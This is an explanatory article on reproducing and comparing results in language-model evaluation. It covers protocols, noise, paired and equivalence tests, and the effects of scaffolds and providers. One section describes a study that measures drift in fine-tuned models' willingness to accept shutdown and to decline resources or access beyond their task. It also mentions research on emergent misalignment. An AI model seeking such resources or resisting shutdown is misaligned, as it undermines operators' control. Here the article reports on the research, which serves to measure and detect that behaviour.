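# Reproducing and comparing results in interpretability and language-model evaluation studies

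## How two experiments can be compared

Language-model evaluation measures what a model can do, or how it tends to behave, by giving it tasks and scoring what it writes. Interpretability studies what happens inside the model while it writes. As in other experimental fields, two groups can measure what looks like the same thing and publish different numbers. Sometimes the models differ. Often the groups used different prompts, allowed answers of different lengths, asked different numbers of questions or had different judges mark the answers. The methods for telling these cases apart come mostly from older sciences, and they need some adjustment because a model can answer the same question a thousand times with no memory of its earlier answers.

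### Protocols

A protocol is everything researchers fix before they obtain a score: the items (the questions or tasks), the prompt, the sampling settings, the token limit, the number of runs, the software and the scoring rule. Tokens are the word pieces a model reads and writes, and the token limit is the maximum number it may produce per item. The best-known sampling setting is temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable next token, and higher values make its output more varied.

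A complete list of experimental settings is long. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a test of programming in deliberately obscure languages, reports the model versions, the temperature (0.2 for the main runs and 0.8 for a side study), the limit of 32,000 tokens, the service that relayed the requests, the policy for retrying them, and the statistical tests. The models had no tools or web access. An interpreter ran each program for at most ten seconds, and only an exact match counted as correct.

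Changing one setting can change the result even when the model stays the same. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eleven models to describe the structure of a prompt in a machine-readable format. Eight of them returned invalid output with a limit of 1,500 tokens but valid output with a limit of 8,000. Someone who saw only the 1,500-token run would have concluded that most of these models could not do the task.

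A score therefore depends on both the model and the protocol, and two scores are comparable only under a matched protocol, in which everything except the factor under study is the same. Developers often compare models without one. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on new open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Twenty-two took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and only eight reran the rival models under a single setup. When a report copies a score, readers cannot tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models, the evaluation procedures or both. Language models classified the reports for this survey and no human has checked their classifications, although a script confirmed that every supporting quotation appears in the report it came from.

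### Reproduction, replication and superseding runs

A reproduction repeats a study with the original materials and settings to see whether it gives the same numbers. A replication tests the same claim with new data, models or code. These definitions follow the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), but usage varies widely. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) uses "replicability" for a rerun with the same model, prompt and settings, and "robustness" for whether a result holds with other models or prompts.

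Reproducing a result and comparing it with another have different standards of success. In much of computational science, a second researcher who runs the original code on the original data can expect exactly the same numbers. Language models often don't give identical outputs, even at temperature zero. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran one unmodified model on two machines, and the outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens because the machines added long series of numbers in a different order and so rounded them differently. Getting the same numbers also doesn't prove that a result is correct, since a bug in the code will produce the same wrong number every time.

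The National Academies hold that one failed replication does not refute a result, because a replication can fail for many reasons other than the claim being false, such as unrecognised variability in the thing being studied. They also reject the popular practice of accepting a replication only when both studies reach statistical significance. It is better to check whether the results are consistent given the uncertainty in each. If the first study finds an effect of 6 points, give or take 5, and the second finds 5 points, give or take 6, only the first is significant, but the two estimates differ by just 1 point, well within the uncertainty of either.

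A superseding run is a later run whose authors say its figure should be cited in place of an earlier run's. They also have to state the rule for choosing between runs, because the rule can change the result. Sarkar ranked eight models by how consistently they described the same prompt, using measurements from several partly overlapping campaigns. The share of model-and-prompt pairs that gave the same set of elements on every run was 28% when the campaign with the larger time budget took precedence and 20.5% when the earliest campaign did. Switching rules changed four of the table's eight rows and the rank of three models. Both rules are defensible, and Sarkar had at first applied one of them without recording it.

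A rerun may also be impossible. The provider withdrew four of the eight models within ten weeks of the measurements, so nobody can now repeat the study as designed. Sarkar could still re-analyse it because 293 of the raw outputs were on disk.

### Noise

Even under a matched protocol, two scores differ partly by chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources. Prediction noise arises because a model answers the same question differently on different runs. Data noise arises because the researchers could have drawn a different and equally good sample of questions. Expressed as variances (the average squared distance from the mean), the two add up:

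total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Repeated runs on a fixed set of questions measure only the prediction noise. In Wang's example, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and both answer identically every time, so repeated runs would show no variation. But another sample of 100 questions would typically shift A's count by about five, so a lead of two is no evidence that B is better. Measuring prediction noise alone is enough only when the particular questions matter in themselves, as with a published list of driving-test questions or a set of famous open problems.

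The standard error measures the uncertainty in an average score. To calculate it, divide the variance of a single result by the number of questions and take the square root. For a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the standard error is √(0.25/164), or about 4 points. If two such models are compared as though they had answered independent samples of questions, their variances add, which multiplies the standard error by √2, to between 5 and 6 points. The conventional threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors, so one model must lead by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. On a test of 30 questions, a common size for competition-mathematics benchmarks, the standard error for one model that solves half the questions is about 9 points.

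Both models usually sit the same exam, though, and a paired comparison makes use of that. It takes the difference between the models on each question and then averages the differences. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how far the two models succeed and fail on the same questions. In the HumanEval case, a covariance of half the single-model variance gives 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25. The standard error of the difference falls back to about 4 points, and a lead of 8 points is enough. Wang measured more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that this is roughly the usual situation: the paired variance of a difference tends to be close to the plain variance of one model.

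Pairing cannot remove prediction noise, because two models' random errors on a question are independent and add nothing to the covariance. Averaging over *K* runs reduces this noise by dividing the prediction variance by *K*. The two techniques reduce different parts of the total variance, so using both reduces it much more than using either alone.

| Comparison on HumanEval | Standard error of the difference | Lead needed for p < 0.05 |
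|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The gain also appears in real data. Wang compared two training runs of a coding model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is below the threshold. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints (saved states of the model during training) raised it to 3.5.

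Averaging over repeated runs estimates a model's expected accuracy, and with enough runs any difference between two models, however small, will be statistically significant. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and another has a 61% chance. Enough samples will show that the second is better, yet if each model answered by majority vote over its own samples, both would score 100%. How large a difference matters is a separate decision that statistics cannot settle. Wang's findings also come only from tests with right and wrong answers, and the method does not correct for clusters of related questions, such as paraphrases of one another. Errors by an AI judge need separate treatment.

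### Control conditions, null tests and positive controls

A difference can be reliable without its cause being known. The standard way to test a supposed cause is to add a control condition, which lacks that cause but is otherwise the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) is a careful example. Disposition here means a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting that its operator may switch it off, and drift is a change in them. Kaplan fine-tuned (trained further) two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers in the training set ranged from none to all. Each fine-tuned version then answered six paraphrases of each of 30 questions about self-interest, and another language model classified the replies. A reply counted as aligned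 if the model declined resources or access beyond what its task required.

The obvious baseline would have been the model before any fine-tuning. Kaplan instead used a copy fine-tuned on the same questions with correct answers only. This matters because fine-tuning can change behaviour whatever the training set contains. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen refused 31 points fewer harmful requests after training on entirely correct advice. Measured against the original model, a version trained on bad advice would have taken the blame for that drop too. (The figure comes from 35 questions, and Kaplan had not planned the comparison.)

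A null test compares conditions that should not differ, so any difference comes from noise or a fault. Kaplan had every version answer every question twice and compared the two sets of replies. The 95% interval for the difference in self-interest excluded zero for two of the 40 versions, which is the 5% expected by chance. A positive control is a condition in which something must differ. Here it was the version of Qwen trained entirely on harmful advice, which gave the aligned answer 12 points less often than the control (95% interval 8 to 17). Without such a result, a reading of zero elsewhere could mean that the questions were not sensitive enough to detect a difference.

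Kaplan's earlier instrument, for detecting whether cheaper ways of running a model degrade its answers, includes a more demanding null test. It uses speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them. Under the strict acceptance rule, the output provably follows the same probability distribution as the full model's output. An AI judge rating both sets of answers should therefore find no average difference. If it finds one, but finds none between two ordinary samples of the full model, the code that runs the procedure must have a bug. Kaplan caught two bugs this way during development that would otherwise have looked like effects on quality.

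Interpretability researchers can apply the same checks to measurements inside a model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies how narrow training alters a model's broader character. Before running any model, the researchers simulated each main statistic, once with no effect and once with a planted effect of known size. One simulation contained only a curve that levelled off, but comparing it with a naive baseline produced a false positive. The researchers replaced that baseline with one built from measured runs.

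### Many tests, and the claim of no effect

With a threshold of 5%, a test has a one-in-twenty chance of finding a difference when none exists. Across twelve such tests, if they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that exceeds the threshold. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference.) A ranked table of eight models implies 28 pairwise comparisons, and Sarkar states that the study made no correction for them.

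The opposite error is to read a non-significant difference as evidence of equality. A noisy enough experiment will show no significant difference between almost any two things. In the drift study, Llama trained on correct medical advice was about 2 points less aligned on self-interest than the original Llama, a difference well within the noise. But the smallest drift this comparison could reliably detect was 10.8 points, so it could easily have missed a real drift of 5 points. Kaplan defines the smallest reliably detectable drift as the change the test would catch 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. Differences in rare behaviours are even harder to detect. Telling a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

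To claim that there is no meaningful effect, a researcher has to name the smallest effect that would matter, ideally in advance, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies inside that bound in both directions. This is called an equivalence test. It usually consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the bound, which is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies inside the bound. In the earlier study, Kaplan set the bound at 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale. Storing a Qwen model's parameters at 4-bit instead of 16-bit precision changed the rating by +0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.12, so the two versions count as equivalent.

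Significance and equivalence are separate questions, so a result can establish both or neither, and the same study has examples of each. On the hardest problems alone, the 4-bit model's difference was +0.24, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.59. This establishes neither a difference nor equivalence, although the paper's conclusion describes the 4-bit model as indistinguishable in every domain. For speculative decoding on a Llama model, the interval ran from −0.27 to −0.01, so the difference was detectable but too small to matter by the chosen standard. Kaplan's 220 prompts gave an interval of about ±0.11, and narrowing it to ±0.05 would have required about 1,100 prompts.

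A finding that two models are equivalent depends on the test protocol, just as a score does. The version of Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice stayed within 3 points of the control on self-interest with reasoning switched on, but gave the aligned answer 30 points less often than the control with reasoning switched off. The 3-point figure also doesn't account for variation between server instances, which changed measurements of the unmodified model by up to 3 points.

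### The similar-patients replication

A replication from November 2026 uses most of these tools. Anil and colleagues had proposed that a language model could reason from earlier cases, as doctors often do. Before the model predicts a cancer patient's outcome from the clinical notes, a retrieval program finds the most similar past patients and adds their notes and outcomes to the prompt. For glioma, a brain cancer, the larger of two models improved its AUROC from 0.742 to 0.813. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing would score 0.5.

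Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, point out that the original comparison changed three things at once. The prompt with examples was worded differently, it contained labelled examples, and those examples resembled the patient. Only the resemblance corresponds to the idea of learning from similar cases.

The original patient data were not public, so Zhan and colleagues could not reproduce the original study. They kept its retrieval program, prompt wording and scoring procedure, but used another hospital's records, a different outcome (death within 90 days of discharge) and a different model, Qwen3-8B. Because so much had changed, they ruled out comparing absolute scores between the two studies. They compared only versions of the prompt within their own data, testing each on the same 5,666 test records from 11 cancers.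 They counted two versions as different if the 95% interval for the difference in score excluded zero, and as equivalent if the whole interval lay within ±0.03.

| Contrast (first minus second) | Difference in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Similar examples − random examples | +0.006 | −0.006 to 0.018 |
| Similar examples − no examples, matched wording | −0.034 | −0.045 to −0.024 |
| Random examples − no examples, matched wording | −0.043 | −0.054 to −0.032 |
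| Similar examples with true outcomes − with shuffled outcomes | −0.006 | −0.015 to 0.003 |
| No examples, original wording − matched wording | −0.025 | −0.033 to −0.018 |

Adding similar patients to the prompt was equivalent to adding patients drawn at random, and the ranking was worse with either than with the patient's own discharge summary alone. Shuffling the outcomes among the five similar patients made no detectable difference, but this is the weakest of the comparisons. For 48% of the records, all five similar patients had the same outcome, nearly always survival, so shuffling did not change the prompt.

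The last row concerns only wording. The original prompt without examples was shorter and did not explain what its two possible answers meant. This made it a weaker baseline, which gives a prompt with examples an advantage that does not come from the examples.

The choice of metric mattered at least as much. At the default cut-off, accuracy rose from 46.9% with the original wording to 75.1% with the matched wording, and to about 83% with either kind of example. The accuracy gain reported for the method therefore appeared in the new data, but the ranking of patients got worse. Under the original wording, the model predicted death for 69% of patients, although only 16% died. Examples brought the predicted share down to 18%. Adjusting the cut-off without any examples raised accuracy further, to 86.5%. None of these accuracies is much better than the 83.6% obtained by predicting survival for every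 patient.

Zhan and colleagues suggest that the five examples partly replaced a good signal with a poorer one. The more deaths among the examples, the more the model's answer shifted towards death, even when the examples were random and so carried no information about the patient. The neighbours' outcomes alone had an AUROC of about 0.72, compared with 0.86 for the model's prediction from the patient's own summary. Prompt length could also explain the result, since the examples lengthened the prompt from about 2,700 tokens to about 16,000. The team did not run a control that padded the prompt with text revealing no outcomes, which would help to separate the two explanations.

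Zhan and colleagues applied Holm's correction to their twelve secondary contrasts. In one of these, the model without examples beat a simple word-frequency classifier by 0.014, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.025. That difference would be significant on its own, but the corrected p-value was 0.059, so they report no significant difference.

Similar and random patients are equivalent under narrower conditions than the paper's title suggests. With a stronger retrieval program, similar patients beat random ones by 0.021 (0.010 to 0.033). That interval excludes zero and extends past the ±0.03 margin, though the prompt still did worse than the summary alone. The team also set the margin after seeing development results for three of the cancers, though before any test results were known, so it is less independent than a margin fixed at the outset. The finding that examples hurt the ranking is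 better supported, because it does not depend on the margin and it held for a larger model of the same family, Qwen3-32B.

These findings don't show that the original glioma result was wrong, because the earlier study used different models and longer-term outcomes. Its best version also gave the model short summaries, whereas the main replication used full notes. Zhan and colleagues conclude that a control using random examples on the original patients would settle whether similarity contributed to the gain in that study.

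## GPQA-Diamond under different prompts, scaffolds and providers

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions with four options each, and developers often report it when they release a model. It is one of the simplest benchmarks to run because everyone uses the same questions, the model needs no tools, and a short program can find the chosen letter in the reply. But evaluators still choose the prompt wording and sampling settings. In December 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks and collects results, compared four evaluation libraries and found that no two made the same choices.

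| Library | Instruction to the model | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Asks for the correct answer and ends with "Let's think step by step" | None | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line with the answer in a fixed form | Varies by model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Gives the question first, then asks for A, B, C or D | None | 1.0 |
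| Groq's openbench | Asks for a last line with the answer in a fixed form | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

A system message is a standing instruction that the model receives before the question. The first row gives the settings for models reached through an online interface. The prompt's wording can affect the marking as well as the reasoning. If the prompt doesn't specify the answer format, the marking program may miss a correct letter and mark the reply wrong.

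Epoch AI then ran gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with different prompts and temperatures. The model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. At about 77% accuracy on 198 questions, one score has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23/198), or 3.0 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of 4.2 points, so they must be more than 8 points apart to differ significantly. Epoch AI reported no significant difference, and saw variation of about this size even when it repeated the same implementation.

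A paired comparison would be more sensitive, since every setting used the same questions. If the covariance between settings were as high as Wang usually found between models, the standard error would fall to about 3 points, and a 6-point gap would be right at the threshold for statistical significance. But 74% and 80% are the lowest and highest of several results, and chance alone makes the gap between extremes larger than the gap between two settings chosen in advance.

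These results don't rule out that some prompts lower scores. The unpaired 95% interval for the 6-point difference runs from about −2 to +14 points, and the smallest difference such a test would reliably detect is about 12 points. A prompt that lowered the score by 5 points would usually go undetected. Repeated runs would narrow the interval, and evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs of GPQA-Diamond.

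Some evidence suggests that the prompt has little effect on GPQA-Diamond scores. Epoch AI reports that the scores developers publish match those from independent runs, even though the libraries differ. It limits this conclusion to modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks, and notes that earlier models were more sensitive to wording.

### Scaffolds

A model answers each GPQA-Diamond question in a single reply. In an agentic benchmark, it takes many steps, and the scaffold determines its tools, its instructions and when it must stop. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) treats both figures as percentage points. If so, they are well beyond sampling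 noise, because with this many tasks a gap of about 6 points is significant even between unpaired scores.

An earlier review, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), shows where such differences come from. It describes SWE-agent, a scaffold that displays files 100 lines at a time and checks the syntax of each edit. Other scaffolds generate several solutions and select one, which raises both the score and the cost. In Epoch AI's own set-up, some models often failed to call the tools, and each time this happened they failed the task. Brand and Denain put the benefit of a good scaffold at up to 20%, but one of their examples shows a larger difference. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. Different groups ran the two tests, so the scaffold may not account for the whole gap.

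In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared scaffolds on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved one Claude Opus model's accuracy on the Level 2 questions by up to 28 points. Before the experiment, Starace had predicted a gap of at least 10 points.

Small tests can exaggerate the effect of changing scaffolds. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) includes a trial on τ-bench, a customer-service test in which a second model plays the customer. GPT-4o showed the largest scaffold effect, solving 10 of 15 tasks with one scaffold and 6 with another. But when the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an identical configuration at temperature zero, its total rose from 11 to 13. Rerunning the test could therefore produce a difference half as large as the largest scaffold effect.

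It is also unclear whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. Epoch AI says the effect is largest for weaker models, and the SWE-bench Verified scores collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) seem to support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranges from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds, and the newer Claude Opus models only from 73.2% to 77.6%, though the Opus range combines two models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and covers fewer scaffolds. In Starace's controlled test, however, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction.

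For some recent models, the scaffold mostly affects how many tokens they use. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three open-weight models attempted 642 coding tasks under three scaffolds. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with a scaffold that offered only a command line, and 1.3 million with one that added tools for reading, searching and editing files. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million under all three. Two of the scaffolds also introduced a fault by giving the agent a different copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, from the grader's. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt a component with its copy and the grader then crashed.

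### Providers

Most evaluators run large open-weight models through a company that hosts them, so that company's software becomes part of the protocol. To measure its effect, Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, kept everything else the same and averaged four runs. Every model's score differed by provider, though some differed more than others.

Many of the differences came from failed requests. When a provider receives too many requests, it returns a rate-limit error instead of an answer. Epoch AI counted a question as wrong after three failed attempts. If a model answers 77% of questions correctly but one question in ten fails all three times, its measured score drops to about 69%. This rule makes sense for judging a provider, since a customer would not get an answer either, but it would make a ranking of models misleading. For its published rankings,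 Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before reporting a score.

Other faults are harder to see because the provider still returns a reply. Some providers sent empty or cut-off replies before the model had reached its token limit. Others enforced a lower limit than they advertised, even when the request specified a higher one. A model that runs out of tokens before answering gets the same mark as one that answers wrongly. The larger gpt-oss model needs over 32,000 tokens for some GPQA-Diamond questions, so Epoch AI excluded providers with lower limits from that test.

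The gpt-oss models accept a reasoning-effort level of low, medium or high. Epoch AI sent its requests through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, but OpenRouter did not pass the level on correctly to Amazon Bedrock, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Someone who tested only the high setting would have recorded a low score without seeing an error message. Running all three levels works as a positive control, because more reasoning should change the result.

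The interface can matter even when the developer hosts the model. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface compared with the older format that most providers support. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 points on τ-bench between its own interface and that older format. Both figures come from companies with an interest in having evaluators use their preferred interface. (OpenRouter paid for Epoch AI's requests on its platform, and Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control.)

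Epoch AI found more bugs with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the established Qwen3. Providers tend to fix these bugs over time, but independent evaluators want to publish scores as soon as a model comes out, when bugs are most common.

Comparing benchmark scores may not reveal that a provider is serving a model differently. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested a DeepSeek model through its official service and six outside providers. They sent each service the same 12 short contexts many times and compared the distribution of its one-token replies with the probabilities from the official service. The official service passed when compared with itself as a null test, while all six outside providers differed from it significantly. However, the size of the difference had little detectable relation to accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

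Long tasks may be more sensitive to the choice of provider. Wu and colleagues also had each route write 20 long passages and measured how far each passage departed from what the official model would be expected to write. The provider with the most extreme departures passed 82.6% of the shortest quarter of tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but only 13.6% of the longest quarter. However, longer tasks are often harder for any model, and the gap between this provider and the comparison route did not grow steadily with length. The researchers also ran the two tests at different times, so they present the link between the two results as exploratory.

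### One standard scaffold or the best scaffold for each model

For agentic benchmarks, Epoch AI recommends giving all models the same scaffold when the goal is to compare them, and giving each model the scaffold that suits it best when the goal is to find out what the best systems can do.

When every model uses the same standard scaffold, a difference in scores cannot come from one model having better tools. The scaffold can also be small and public, so that others can rerun the test. Tuning a scaffold for each model loses both advantages and risks fitting the scaffold to the benchmark, so that the score improves without any gain on other work.

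A standard scaffold can understate what a model can do, which is the argument for using the best one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks. The model scored 45.9% under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, the product in which Anthropic's customers use it. The lower number is misleading for someone asking whether a system can already do a certain kind of work. A common scaffold may also favour models trained with similar tools, because developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others, as Brand and Denain point out.

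Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put numbers on this choice. They analysed 29,923 agent runs from nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models:

reliability = M / (M + T/*t* + S/*s* + R/*ts*)

Here M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, T is the variance from some models doing better on particular tasks, S is the variance from some models doing better with particular scaffolds, and R is the remaining noise. The benchmark has *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds. A value of 1 means the ranking contains no noise. Adding tasks shrinks T/*t* and R/*ts* but not S/*s*, so we can't find out whether a model's lead depends on the scaffold by adding tasks.

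Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking complete systems (each a model with its scaffold), but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

These results support a third option, which is to run every model under several scaffolds and report how much the ranking changes. This costs more, and the current estimates are imprecise because six of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds and the other three had three. On Online-Mind2Web, for example, the agreement between rankings from two different scaffolds was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

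In practice, evaluators combine the approaches. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a simple standard loop with a command line and two editing tools, and since February 2026 it has also included results from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. That month Epoch AI also upgraded its own scaffold, the test environments and the token limits, and reran key models. Scores rose significantly for the same models, but because all three changed at once, the rise cannot be credited to the scaffold alone. The default graph now leaves out the older results. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, made a similar change of software.

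Researchers can also check a new set-up against a known result. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's reported figures for GPT-5.4 with Codex. Matching figures make a major software fault less likely, though they cover only the model and scaffold tested.

### What papers disclose

A second team needs to know what these settings were to match any of them. In *ReproEvalCard*, Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) audited 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 on systems that combine a language model with other components, such as a search engine or tools. They checked each paper for eight items, including the prompts, the judge's settings, the tool descriptions and the logs of intermediate steps, and marked each item as present, partial or missing. They marked a prompt as present only if it appeared in full, and as partial if the paper gave just a general description.

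Randomness controls were missing from 75% of the papers. These controls include fixed random seeds (numbers that make a program's random choices repeatable), the number of runs and the sampling strategy. A paper with a single run and no seed counted as lacking them. Logs of intermediate steps were missing from 61% of the papers, the prompts or criteria for judging from 37%, and the judge's configuration from 27%.

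Pattnayak and Bhatia also tried to reconstruct the evaluations in 20 of the papers from the text and appendix alone, ignoring any published code. They report success for two. By their own rule the number should be zero, because success required complete prompts, sampling settings and model details, and their breakdown lists none of the 20 as giving any of these in full. Some papers would also do better if the test allowed the use of their code. Pattnayak and Bhatia propose a standard form for researchers to record these details.

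Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, went further and reran the experiments. They started with 85 articles from two software-engineering conferences in 2024. Many left out basic settings:

| Detail | Articles reporting it, of 85 |
|---|---|
| Which model was used | 77 |
| Prompts or prompt templates | 50 |
| Temperature | 29 |
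| How the study handled limits on input length | 22 |
| Other sampling settings (top-p and top-k) | 14 |

Sixty-nine of the articles used OpenAI models. Of these, 18 came with code and data that looked complete, and only five of those ran, after repairs. The team repeated each of the five up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study, and estimated the range that should contain 95% of runs. They counted an original figure as reproducible if it fell within that range. Two of the five studies reproduced in part and three did not reproduce.

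Some of the failures were large. One study had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other languages, but the reruns gave 45.6% to 55.3%. The original article did not specify the exact version of GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. In another study, a method for adding information to prompts did worse than its baseline at summarising Python and PHP code when rerun. The reruns used a possibly newer version of GPT-3.5, so they were not strict reproductions and cannot distinguish an error in the original work from a change in the model.

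The test is also easier to pass when results are noisy. In one of the partly reproduced studies, the precision of a single configuration varied between 50% and 82% across runs, so almost any plausible original figure would have fallen within that range. In the other, the results of a program for analysing computer logs were so stable that the original score of 0.857 failed because the lowest rerun score was 0.862. A margin fixed in advance, as in an equivalence test, would have been a more even standard for the two studies.

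The Association for Computing Machinery awards a badge to articles whose materials reviewers have judged reusable. About a year after the conferences, half of the articles with this badge had materials that were incomplete, did not work or lacked adequate instructions. Most of the obstacles, such as missing files and unspecified versions of supporting programs, also occur in other software research. The only obstacle specific to commercial language models was that some models had been retired. This affected five of the 18 studies, and the team could not fix it.

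## Mathematical-reasoning gains re-measured with more runs

A single run on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond leaves the score uncertain by several percentage points. In early 2025, many papers on mathematical reasoning relied on a test with 30 questions. Most of these papers applied reinforcement learning to small open-weight models. In this method, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program rewards those with correct final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. The most common algorithm, GRPO, compares each solution's reward with the average for the group of solutions to the same problem. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model.

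The reported gains from training models with reinforcement learning were often large. In April 2025, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested many of the models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Much stronger models have since replaced all of them, but the same measurement problems still arise.

Hochlehnert and colleagues began by listing how the original developers had measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition. These are some of the entries:

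| Model | Training | Temperature | Token limit | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Supervised | 0.6 | 32,768 | 64 |
| OpenThinker-32B | Supervised | 0.7 | 32,768 | 5 |
| LIMO | Supervised | 0 | 32,768 | 1 |
| II-Thought-1.5B | Reinforcement | 0.6 | 32,768 | 64 |
| Open-RS (three versions) | Reinforcement | 0.6 | 32,768 | 32 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement | 0.6 | 32,768 | 16 |
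| STILL-3-1.5B | Reinforcement | 0.6 | 32,768 | 5 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement | 0.4 | 3,072 | 4 |
| Oat-Zero | Reinforcement | 0 | 3,000 | 1 |

The token limits were short because LIMR and Oat-Zero build on Qwen2.5-Math, which can handle only 4,096 tokens in total. The developers chose the temperatures and numbers of runs themselves. They also used seven different evaluation programs, in addition to custom code.

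### Thirty questions

With 30 questions, each correct answer adds 3.3 points to the score. For a model that solves 30% of them, the standard error of a single run is √(0.3 × 0.7/30), or 8.4 points. If we treat the scores of two such models as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 12 points, so one model would have to lead by about 23 points for the difference to be significant.

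Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the prediction noise separately by running nine models 20 times each on the same questions, changing only the random seed. They report a standard deviation in accuracy of 5 to 15 points, but on 30 independent questions the standard deviation cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and none of the AIME 2024 values in their results table is above 8.9. The larger figures seem more likely to be the gap between a model's best and worst runs, because 20 runs with a standard deviation of 4 points typically span about 15 points.

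Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.5 points. Averaging more runs does not reduce the data noise, which is nearly 7 points for this model.

### Temperature, hardware and software

Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 changed a model's average accuracy by up to 15 points. Varying top-p, which restricts each choice to the most probable tokens, changed it by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures usually gave higher accuracy but less stable scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend tuning both settings for each model and then keeping them fixed across tests.

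They also ran identical configurations on five computing clusters with different processors and memory. On AIME 2024, the results differed by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. Hardware probably explains only part of this, because for a model as variable as Open-RS, five ten-run averages would typically span 3 to 6 points by chance.

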